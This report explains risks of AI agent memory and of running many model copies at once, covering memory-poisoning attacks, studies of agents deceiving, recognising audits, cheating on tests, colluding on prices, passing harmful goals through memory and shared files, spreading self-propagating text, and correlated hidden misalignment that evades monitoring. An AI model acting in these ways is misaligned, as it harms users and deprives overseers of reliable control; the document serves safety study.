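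Both errors occurred. The researchers rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instructions behind them. But unsafe actions also rose to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 when the agents received the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. Original records therefore reduce the problem but do not solve it. Reading the notes is not a complete check either, because a note's breadth did not consistently predict unsafe actions.

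The researchers chose later tasks to which the memory should not apply, and they loaded it automatically every time. In real use, a system with hundreds of notes might never retrieve the wrong one. The experiment measures what agents do once an unsuitable memory is in the context, and several recent models often acted on it. The notes about software tests barely affected cheating by Claude Fable 5, the newest model, but after complaints about soft feedback it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments.

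### DeChant's argument about memory of past events

Before these experiments, DeChant (2025) had argued in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that episodic memory deserves particular attention. Episodic memory is a record of events in which the agent took part, including what happened, where and when. An agent needs it to remember a trip to Paris, but not to know that Paris is the capital of France.

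DeChant's first concern is deception. An agent can deny something without remembering anything, but to maintain a complicated lie for weeks it has to remember what it has done and what it has told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is only indirect evidence, because a scratchpad gives a model more room to reason as well as somewhere to store things, and the experiment did not test memory across sessions.

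Memory could also improve an agent's situational awareness, which is its understanding of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. An agent that remembers many sessions might notice a pattern in the timing or content of safety audits and behave well only during them. A model without memory may still recognise a test from clues in a single prompt, but a record of earlier audits would give it more evidence.

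An agent may also remember things its user would rather it forgot. One person could use a household robot's memories to spy on another, a company could collect commercially valuable facts about its customers, and a government could search the memories for signs of political organising.

Finally, DeChant expects memory to make agents less predictable. Nobody can know before release what an agent will experience, or which experiences it will combine when it makes a plan. Suppose a robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. Later, when the owner asks for cookies, the robot enters the neighbour's flat and takes some sugar, because it did not understand that the owner had asked the neighbour's permission.

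Researchers have since found good evidence for this last concern. The agents in *The Memory Trap* made much the same mistake as the robot, repeating an action from an earlier session without the condition that had made it acceptable. In the password experiment, agents also behaved unsafely because they followed their own old notes. On unwanted retention, Chen and colleagues extracted secrets from chat histories, which shows that people can obtain stored information by questioning an agent.

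The evidence on deception is less direct. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers instructed agents to pursue harmful goals. The agents could write these goals into persistent memory for a later agent to pursue, even if that agent ran on a different model. When the memory feature was switched off, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. This shows that memory can carry a harmful goal from one agent to another, but the agents did not develop the goals themselves. The experiment also did not test whether agents would learn to recognise audits. DeChant describes a plausible mechanism for this, but how likely it is remains unclear.

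DeChant also sees ways memory could make agents safer. People can't watch everything an agent does, so they need a record of its actions to monitor it and to explain its behaviour afterwards. If an agent plans by recalling past events, people could steer it by deleting some memories or adding examples of what to avoid. An agent's history may also be the easiest kind of information to keep from it, because it can look up almost any public fact on the internet but not its own past.

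The case for monitoring is sound, but it supports keeping logs more than giving agents memories, because an operator can store a complete record for human reviewers without ever showing it to the agent. Steering an agent through its memories, however, does require the agent to use them.

DeChant proposes four rules to keep these benefits and limit the risks. People should be able to understand the memories, users should be able to add and delete them, the memories should be separable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to change them after forming them. Current text-based memories largely meet the first three. The fourth conflicts with the common practice of letting agents revise their notes, but following it might not reduce performance much, given that GPT-5.4 solved more puzzles when it could not edit its old lessons. However, this rule would not have prevented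 most of the errors in *The Memory Trap*, because the notes were often too broad when the agent first wrote them.

### How an attacker plants a false memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker puts misleading content into a web page, an email or a shared document and waits for someone's agent to read it and store it in memory. This works because agents read text from many sources and decide for themselves what to remember. The attacker needs no access to the memory and does not have to be present when the content takes effect.

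At the writing stage, the agent, or a separate program that manages its memory, stores a claim from the document as if the user had made it. The claim may look ordinary, such as that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. A more dangerous claim might be that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address.

Once the false entry is stored, routine maintenance can make it harder to remove. A summary may restate it as a general lesson and omit its source. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which an agent learned new skills from records of its old ones. Deleting the harmful skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance, because later skills had inherited the fault. Deleting those later skills as well recovered more of it, but not all.

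Nothing else happens until a later request causes the system to recall the entry. This may take weeks, and it may never happen if the user does not raise the subject. When it does, the agent treats the entry as background knowledge about the user and may recommend the attacker's product or send a file to the wrong place. The chance that the whole attack works is therefore

P(success) = P(written) × P(recalled | written) × P(acted on | recalled)

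where each bar means "given that". A high figure for one stage can be misleading if another stage usually fails.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the stages separately. They used AI models to search for wording that would work across many documents and false memories, then tested it on 700 combinations of the two. The documents included news articles, legal filings and computer code. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. After recalling a false memory, agents did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of the tests that involved taking actions, depending on the model.

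The full attack succeeded less often. When a separate program managed the memory, the attacker's intended behaviour appeared in 41% to 74% of the conversation tests. In tests where the agent took actions related to the attacker's goal, the highest rate was 66%.

Models also differed greatly in how often they stored false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of the 200 cases with false memories about an agent's actions, so at most 7.5% of these attacks could have fully succeeded, however strongly a stored memory influenced the model later. Susceptibility at the writing stage is evidently not inherent to agents with memory, but the researchers found that the defences they tried were still unreliable across models and against attackers who adapted.

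Pulipaka and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security team on recommendations planted in the memory of AI assistants as evidence that these attacks are practical in realistic settings. However, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that research on memory attacks does not establish how common such attacks are in deployed systems.

### Why checking one session at a time can miss the attack

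A security tool that examines each session separately can miss an attack that spans two of them. For example, an agent might summarise a document for its user and store an address from it as what looks like the user's preference for where to send reports. The agent sends no files and breaks no rules in that session. Three weeks later, the user asks it to export a report, and it sends the report to the stored address. By then the document is gone, and the agent appears to be following the user's own standing instruction.

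Lin and colleagues point out that in delayed attacks generally, the original exposure ends before the harmful action begins, so a check limited to one session can't cover both. To connect the two, the check would need a record of where the memory entry came from, which a plain note doesn't include.

During the first session, the attacker's text is still in the document, so a good filter, or a model as resistant as Sonnet 4.6, may stop it before anything reaches the memory. But in some systems a separate program updates the memory after the conversation, when the agent has already read the document and can't control what the program saves. If the filter misses the text, later filters have much less evidence of an attack, because all that remains is a short, plausible statement about the user.

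Harm from ordinary use is even harder to find this way. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, no document contained an attack, and the agent had written every note itself. Kasneci and Kasneci argue more broadly that risk in systems with memory can build up across sessions that each look safe, so developers should assess whole sequences of interactions.

### Usefulness, extraction and deletion

Memory creates a similar conflict between usefulness and privacy. The agent can repeat what a user told it, which also lets another person extract that information by questioning the agent. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking directly for a secret, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who needed to see the stored data.

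Retrieving more text made secrets easier to extract when the memory held raw transcripts, but not when a model had reduced the transcripts to key facts, because most of the secrets were no longer in memory. Shortening each session to a single sentence reduced extraction to about 2% with GPT-4o-mini but left it at around 27% with Gemma, so a developer can't assume that a setting that protects secrets with one model will do so with another.

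These results probably make summaries look safer than they are, because a summary is much more likely to keep a fact such as a medical diagnosis or a divorce than a random code. An agent could also reveal such a fact in other words, whereas the experiment counted only exact copies of the codes.

Deletion is difficult for the same reason. Chen and colleagues could remove a code from every summary by searching for it, but when a user wants an assistant to forget an illness, there is no single string to search for. A more reliable method is to record which parts of a conversation the model could see when it wrote each summary and delete every summary that might contain the unwanted fact.

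Lin and colleagues report that in a system called LinEra, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the stored summaries when the model summarised whole sessions, and the system's score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the summaries, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A developer can thus make deletion thorough with little loss of summaries or performance, but has to decide how to divide up the memory before anyone asks to delete something.

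## How running many instances at once raises capability

A model without memory can still achieve more if its operator runs many instances of it at once. In the simplest arrangement, every instance attempts the same task independently, and the operator keeps the best result. Instances can also vote on an answer, take instructions from a lead agent or share their findings as equals. Each arrangement suits some tasks, but for some tasks a single agent does better than any group.

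### Many attempts at one task

Suppose an agent solves a certain task with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If k instances attempt the task independently, the chance that all of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. Therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 attempts give 63%, and 500 give 99%. An operator who can afford to run 500 agents is therefore almost certain to get a result that a single agent would rarely achieve.

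*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured this effect as coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, one open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. That was more than the 43% that the best system then available solved with one attempt.

Even so, 56% is far less than the formula seems to predict. If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them.

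### Why real gains are smaller

The main reason is that 15.9% is an average over easy and hard bugs. If the model had a 31.8% chance on half of the bugs and no chance on the rest, the average would be the same, but coverage could never exceed 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, a 2025 follow-up, found that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with more attempts, while the average over many problems falls much more slowly because a few have a very low chance of success per attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper limit on coverage.

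When p is zero, extra attempts don't help. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia family of small models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and no model solved any of them.

A few failed attempts can't show whether p, an agent's chance of success on each attempt, is zero or just small. An agent with p = 0.01 fails ten times in a row about 90% of the time, but would probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding more problems to a benchmark doesn't remove this uncertainty. If testers make only n attempts at each problem, their results are compatible with a range of success rates for more than n attempts.

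The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose 500 agents all start from the same copy of a program, and there is a 10% chance that this copy includes a file they need. With the file, each agent succeeds 10% of the time, and without it they all fail. Each agent's overall chance of success is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 500 succeeds is about 10%, instead of the 99% the formula gives.

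Repeated runs of one model on the same question seem to be nearly independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of a small model on 500 mathematics problems and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly varied between sessions beyond chance (a correlation of 0.0007). Agents that share files, tools or a server have more causes of failure in common.

Even fully independent agents can waste effort by finding the same thing. Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, which can also make them fail together. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe searching software for security flaws. They told each agent to concentrate on a different file so that hundreds of agents would not report the same bug. One search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious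 flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Finally, an operator has to recognise a success to use it. Carlini and colleagues had software that checked whether a reported memory error was real, and mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean. Most checks are less reliable, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limits the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are correct and pass the available tests, and another 0.5% are wrong but also pass. An operator who keeps trying until a program passes will get a correct one two times in three. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

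Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran those programs through a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set but failed the second, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. If a wrong program did some harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten. These models are old, but the limit applies to any model whose checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

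### Choosing an answer by vote

If there is no checker, the operator can ask many instances the same question and take the most common answer. Suppose 30 of 100 instances give the correct answer and the other 70 give many different wrong ones, with no wrong answer appearing more than ten times. The vote is right even though most of the instances are wrong. But if 40 instances make the same mistake, the vote selects that mistake, and asking 10,000 instances instead of 100 only makes that outcome more certain.

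Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, and a vote among the attempts was right 45% of the time. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so the correct answer often appeared but lost the vote. Voting accuracy had nearly stopped improving after 64 attempts.

Brown and colleagues had found the same gap on another set of mathematics problems. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best method of choosing an answer without a checker improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A stronger model's most common answer will more often be correct, but beyond a certain point extra votes don't improve accuracy.

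### Lead agents and subagents

Instances can also divide a task instead of repeating the same work, as they do in voting and independent attempts. A lead agent breaks the task into parts and writes instructions for each one, and the scaffold starts a subagent with an empty context for each part. The subagents work at the same time and return their results to the lead agent, which combines them. Together they can read far more than would fit into one context window, but the lead agent sees only what they report.

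Peers have no lead agent. They exchange messages or files, often through a shared forum, and each decides what to do next. (In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated built a board of this kind for themselves.)

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these arrangements across 260 combinations of model, task and design. They gave groups and single agents the same total computing budget, so each member of a group had less to spend. The table shows how the average success rate changed compared with a single agent:

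| Task | Separate agents | Lead agent | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The financial task divides naturally. One subagent can read the news and regulations, another the company's official filings, and a third can look at its operations. In the Minecraft task, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent crafted an object in three steps, by looking up the recipe, putting the materials in place and then crafting. In the group, the lead agent sent one subagent to find the recipe and another to check the materials, although the third subagent could see all of this itself. The group used much of its budget on messages about a job too small to divide.

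The column for separate agents provides little evidence about the independent attempts described above, because the software in this study joined the agents' outputs together without taking a vote or trying to pick the best.

Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to make the result worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It makes sense that there is less to gain when a single agent already does well, but the exact threshold is doubtful because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The analysis also included groups of no more than four agents, and the models date from 2025.

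Other comparisons have also favoured simple methods. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) summarises one with equal budgets, in which a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. In another, with unequal budgets, a vote among five attempts beat most automatically designed groups, even though the groups cost up to ten times as much.

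### Small teams of peers

Teams of peers do better on long tasks where software can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 such tasks, including speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Each agent ran for up to 12 hours on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers compared three ways of using 100 agents: 100 separate attempts, ten teams of ten and, on four of the tasks, one team of 100. Team members shared a forum and had no assigned roles.

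Separate attempts soon stopped helping much, and 50 agents already achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did. A little statistics explains why. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ (the standard deviation), the best of N attempts scores on average

best score = μ + σ a<sub>N</sub>

where a<sub>N</sub> is about 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts therefore adds less than the one before. Raising the average μ adds its full amount however many attempts there are.

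Teamwork raised the average. On a machine-learning task with a maximum score of 100, one agent averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The formula gives

100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82

ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92

The formula predicts a gain of about 13% from forming teams, and the measured gain was 17%. Across all 12 tasks, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than 100 separate agents, and did better on ten of the tasks. The largest gain came on a difficult formal proof, where the best separate agent scored 19.0 and the best team scored 54.8. The bell curve is often a poor fit, but the formula correctly predicted which method would score higher on nine of the 12 tasks.

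The forum posts suggest that the gains came from agents building on each other's successes. Agents reported what they had tried and the score they got, often with a tag such as WIN or FAIL. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

Such copying also draws the agents towards one approach, which may be why the largest teams did badly. On all four tasks where the researchers tried a single team of 100, splitting the agents into ten teams raised the score by 8% to 30%. This result is less certain than the others because the researchers ran the larger teams only one to five times at each size, and because the forum's index showed members of the largest teams only the newest and unread posts.

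When Wang and colleagues put a lead agent in charge, the teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks in that comparison. Workers had to wait for instructions and could learn of a discovery only through the lead agent. A lead agent had helped in Kim and colleagues' financial task. The results probably differ because a lead agent can divide a financial report into sections in advance, whereas in an open-ended search the useful information is whatever an agent has just discovered.

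Small teams can also make a weaker model competitive with a much stronger one. At the same price, teams of the Qwen model beat five separate agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. This result depended on a reliable score, which the operator needed to choose between teams.

### Parallel streams inside one model

*Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (Chen, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes running several streams of calculation inside a single model, which is quite different from running many instances at once. To predict each token, the method adds a different learned prefix to the same input for each stream, passes all the streams through the same weights at once, and combines the results into one prediction.

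The benefit grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of streams. Eight streams improve a model about as much as giving it 1.8 times as many weights, according to the researchers' formula for computer code. Moving a model with 1.6 billion weights to eight streams took 22 times less additional memory than enlarging it to reach the same performance.

A model with eight streams is still one instance. The streams work on the same text and produce one shared output, so they cannot try different solutions, search different files or send each other messages. The researchers also trained the model to use the streams, whereas an operator can start more instances of an existing model without further training. The experiments covered models with up to 4.4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

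### A search for security flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of coordination on work that is easy to divide. The company gave 45 agents the same instruction, to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

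With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. In Anthropic's comparison, independent agents running the same model, each assigned to a different section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The coordinated agents found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent ones about 3.2, so coordination appears to have tripled the number of flaws found per token.

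However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the coordinated agents could look anywhere. Roughly half of the 266 flaws the coordinated agents found were outside the core directories, perhaps in code that other people had examined less carefully. Counting only flaws in the core directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. By the published round numbers, the coordinated agents still found somewhat more flaws per million tokens (about five), but "roughly half" is too vague to support a firm conclusion.

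Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, and each did find flaws the other missed, but the independent agents added just nine to the coordinated agents' 266.

Coordination clearly left the agents free to move to more promising code. They also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The choice of model still mattered a great deal, as a coordinated group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

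### When the work has to fit together

When agents search for flaws, one agent's failure to find one does not spoil another's work. Building a large program is harder to divide among agents, because a change to one part can break another. Anthropic tested this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based text fantasy game. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams, some had prescribed roles such as programmer or play tester, and some had one agent as chief executive.

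All of the games were bad. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. The choice of instructions made little difference.

The models differed in how well they combined their work. A programmer on a shared project proposes a change by opening a pull request, and someone then merges it into the main version. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. For both models, the share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

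Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files. Its game was still poor, so a high merge rate shows that agents are not getting in each other's way but does not measure the quality of what they build.

### When each agent knows something different

Groups of agents can also fail to pool what they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this with hidden profiles, a type of puzzle from social psychology. In one example, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. They all know that one town lies across a bridge and has hotels ready with supplies. One agent alone knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another alone knows that a dam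 upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge. Nobody has told the agents that they hold different information.

Across 65 such puzzles and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. People have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. On three of the puzzles, human participants were right 38.5% of the time after a group discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start.

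The agents could reason well enough once they had shared all the facts. When Li and colleagues made every agent share everything it knew at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a set of 18 puzzles rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Accuracy rose to 80% under a less drastic procedure, in which each agent had to share one or two relevant facts, give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and later summarise the evidence before voting.

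Simply adding an agent that disagreed was less reliable. It roughly doubled the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups on three puzzles but cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%.

Larger groups did worse. Accuracy after discussion was 51% with three agents and 2% with seven. But the three-agent groups were tested on only seven puzzles and the seven-agent groups on a different five, so group size may not account for the whole drop.

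Anthropic repeated this kind of test with newer models, using groups of four that chose between two options. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. Those groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the facts that everyone shared pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so although the strongest models have clearly improved, they still lose accuracy when the facts are spread across a group.

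### What the extra computing power buys

The most dependable benefit of running instances in parallel is speed. A hundred 12-hour attempts would take 50 days one after another but only 12 hours side by side, with about the same amount of computation.

Giving one agent more time may be a poor substitute for running several at once. On Wang and colleagues' machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared their findings for six hours also used 12 agent-hours, but raised the average by 5.4 points.

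However, progress also slows over time when agents work in groups. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel improved results on three of four tasks and made no difference on the fourth. The improvement was 21% on a programming contest problem, but the agents' best score on that problem rose by only 1.2% in the second half of their budget. Letting agents communicate did not prevent the slowdown. On another task, a team whose agents occasionally discarded their sessions finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. This suggests that a long history can limit a group's progress, much as old lessons can mislead a single agent.

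Running many instances also allows a broader search. An operator can get some of this breadth by giving each agent a different file, even if the agents don't communicate. Specialisation is harder to arrange in advance, and the security search is the best evidence here that agents can develop it themselves.

Running many instances takes more computation, including what they use on failed attempts and messages. Kim and colleagues estimate that, to match a single agent's performance, agents working separately needed 58% more tokens, agents working as peers 263% more and groups with a lead agent 285% more. These averages include tasks for which groups were a bad choice.

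Running more agents at once can save time but use more tokens. In a physics experiment reported in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), groups of 5, 18 and 48 agents searched for better conditions for an unusual quantum state of matter. The groups of five used 173 to 271 million tokens and did at least as well per token as agents working alone. The groups of 48 used 936 to 979 million. When the larger groups had used as many tokens as the agents working alone, their results were still worse, but they eventually reached better results in less time.

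## Why copies of one model fail together, and why groups can be less safe than their members

Running more instances gives both rare successes and rare failures more chances to happen. The damage from failures depends on whether they are independent. A system with independent failures can have a couple of bad sessions every day, while one with the same average failure rate whose failures occur together can have none for decades and then thousands at once.

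### Rare behaviour in 20,000 runs

Suppose a company runs 20,000 sessions a day, and each has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of misbehaving, say by deleting files that the user wanted to keep. If the sessions are independent, then on an average day

expected cases = n p = 20,000 × 0.0001 = 2

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>20,000</sup> ≈ 86%

The number of cases varies from day to day, but it would exceed ten on fewer than one day in 100,000, so the company can plan for them. Its staff will probably see a case within a day or two, and they can restore a few users' files while they look for the cause.

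Now suppose that the deletions in all the sessions depend on a single trigger, such as an unusual file in a code library that they all load. On any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the trigger is present, and if it is, every session deletes files. The average is still two cases a day, but each day has either no cases or one in every session.

| | Independent sessions | One shared trigger |
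|---|---|---|
| Average cases per day | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of any cases on a given day | 86% | 0.01% |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | 1.4 | 200 |
| Chance of a whole year without a case | Practically zero | 96% |
| Cases on a very bad day | About ten | 20,000 |

In the second column, averaging over a year of records gives the wrong rate whether or not the trigger appeared that year. A developer will most likely find no cases and conclude that the behaviour almost never happens. If the trigger did appear on one day, the same calculation gives a rate of 1 in 365, which is 27 times too high.

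Running more tests under the same conditions doesn't help much either. If ρ is the correlation between any two sessions, n sessions give only as much information about the failure rate as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sessions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between sessions is 0, all 20,000 sessions count as independent tests. If ρ is 0.01, they provide only as much evidence as about 100 independent sessions, and if ρ is 1, only as much as one. Even a weak correlation therefore removes most of the reassurance a large test seems to provide.

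The harm may also grow faster than the number of cases. Support staff can help two users restore lost files from a backup, but 20,000 requests in one morning could overwhelm them.

One of Anthropic's own safety arguments assumes independence. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company reasons that if the model ever attempted a serious attack on its systems, it would probably do so more than once, so staff would have several chances to notice. Suppose the model attacks with probability p at each of n good opportunities. Exactly one attack is most likely when p = 1/n, and even then

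P(exactly one attack) = (1 − 1/n)<sup>n−1</sup>

which falls towards 37% as n grows. The model would therefore attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. With a shared trigger there would also be either no attacks or many, but the many could come at the same moment, and catching the first would no longer help to prevent the second.

### How alike the copies are

Most of the evidence that copies of a model behave similarly comes from fairly harmless tasks. In an early version of the game-building experiment described above, 30 agents running one model started work at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that Anthropic ran with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group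 to make something impressive, over half of the agents built either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

Similar choices do more damage when the agents depend on something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Requesting slots more often may well help a single agent, but when all of them do it, hardly any work gets through.

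In another test, between three and eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down in this setting. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Price matching alone is weaker evidence, since ordinary competitors also do it, but the result suggests that removing the private channel may not be enough to make sellers running the same model compete.

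Anthropic cautions that real-world agents will vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and not all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared 240 people with groups of AI agents on a task in which everyone chooses a road and crowding slows the journey. Journeys averaged less than 60 minutes for 129 of the people and none of the agents. People had lasting preferences that differed from one person to the next, which may be why they spread out after a shared warning while the agents moved together. However, groups of agents running the same model stayed close to an even split when they received only a tip and no warning, except for groups of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

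In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had a job to complete and could choose between a resource with room for six jobs and one with room for two. When they all saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger resource in all 24 runs. Six jobs got done, and the two places on the smaller resource stayed empty. One way to avoid this is to give each agent a private random number between 0 and 1 and tell those with a number below 0.22 to use the smaller resource. On average, this sends about two of the nine agents there without any discussion.

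The random number works by making the agents' contexts differ. Giving each agent its own long-term memory could have a similar effect, since each would build up its own history. A shared memory would make their contexts more alike, because every agent would get the same text.

### Misalignment that appears only in some situations

A shared taste in branch names matters little. It would be much more serious if the copies shared a harmful tendency that appeared only under certain conditions. Anthropic's April risk report distinguishes two forms of misalignment, which here means pursuing goals that the developer and users do not want. In coherent misalignment, one fairly consistent set of unwanted goals influences most of what the model does, even if it usually hides them. In context-dependent misalignment, only certain inputs bring out unwanted goals, and the model is genuinely safe the rest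 of the time. These are two ends of a scale, for which Anthropic suggests a rough measure:

coherence = inputs that set off misaligned processing ÷ all possible inputs

Calculating this would take a complete understanding of what happens inside the model, which nobody has.

Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous than context-dependent misalignment. A coherently misaligned model is more likely to act on the best opportunities for harm, can combine many small actions across sessions, and may have learned during training to hide its goals. But context-dependent misalignment is harder to find before release, because testers may never produce the input that triggers it and the model is safe on every other input. Anthropic therefore relies more on monitoring the model in use to catch this form.

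In its August 2026 report, Anthropic judged the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment to be low, but with less confidence than it had in ruling out a more pervasive kind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the distinction offers much comfort, because the context could be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it. The model would then behave badly throughout ordinary use while counting as a narrow exception in the tests.

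The number of copies matters because identical instances will probably respond to the same rare situation in the same way. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, makes this point in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). Thousands of instances might suddenly change behaviour at once, even if the model has no lasting hidden goal.

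### Two routes to the same failure

Anderson describes two ways this could happen. A harmful idea can spread from one agent to another through messages, files or code comments. (During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue.) Many agents may also encounter the same thing in their environment without any contact with each other. For example, thousands of agents at an AI company might work on the same codebase, and a piece of text in it that triggers misalignment in one could do the same to the others.

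The first route takes time and leaves traces. Anthropic argued in April that its agents could pass ideas to each other only through text, which software or employees monitor to some extent. If a large piece of troubling information spread to hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably notice it. A first attempt to spread it might also fail and reveal the problem.

Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested this route with text that makes each agent pass it on. An algorithm repeatedly varied the text and kept the versions that spread best. The resulting ideas spread through a small team working on shared code and along a chain of agents that met only briefly. Anderson reads the study as showing that the risk is currently easy to reduce, but adds that ideas that arise naturally in large groups may be hard to simulate.

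In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research calls the spread of misalignment during use the most plausible way for an AI system to become consistently hostile to its developers in the near future, even if its motives were largely harmless at release. If so, an assessment completed before release can be accurate and still go out of date.

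Anthropic's argument about traces applies much less to the second route, the shared-trigger case in the table. When the trigger is already in the environment, agents don't need to send each other anything unusual, and staff may not have days in which to notice the idea spreading.

### Copies as checkers

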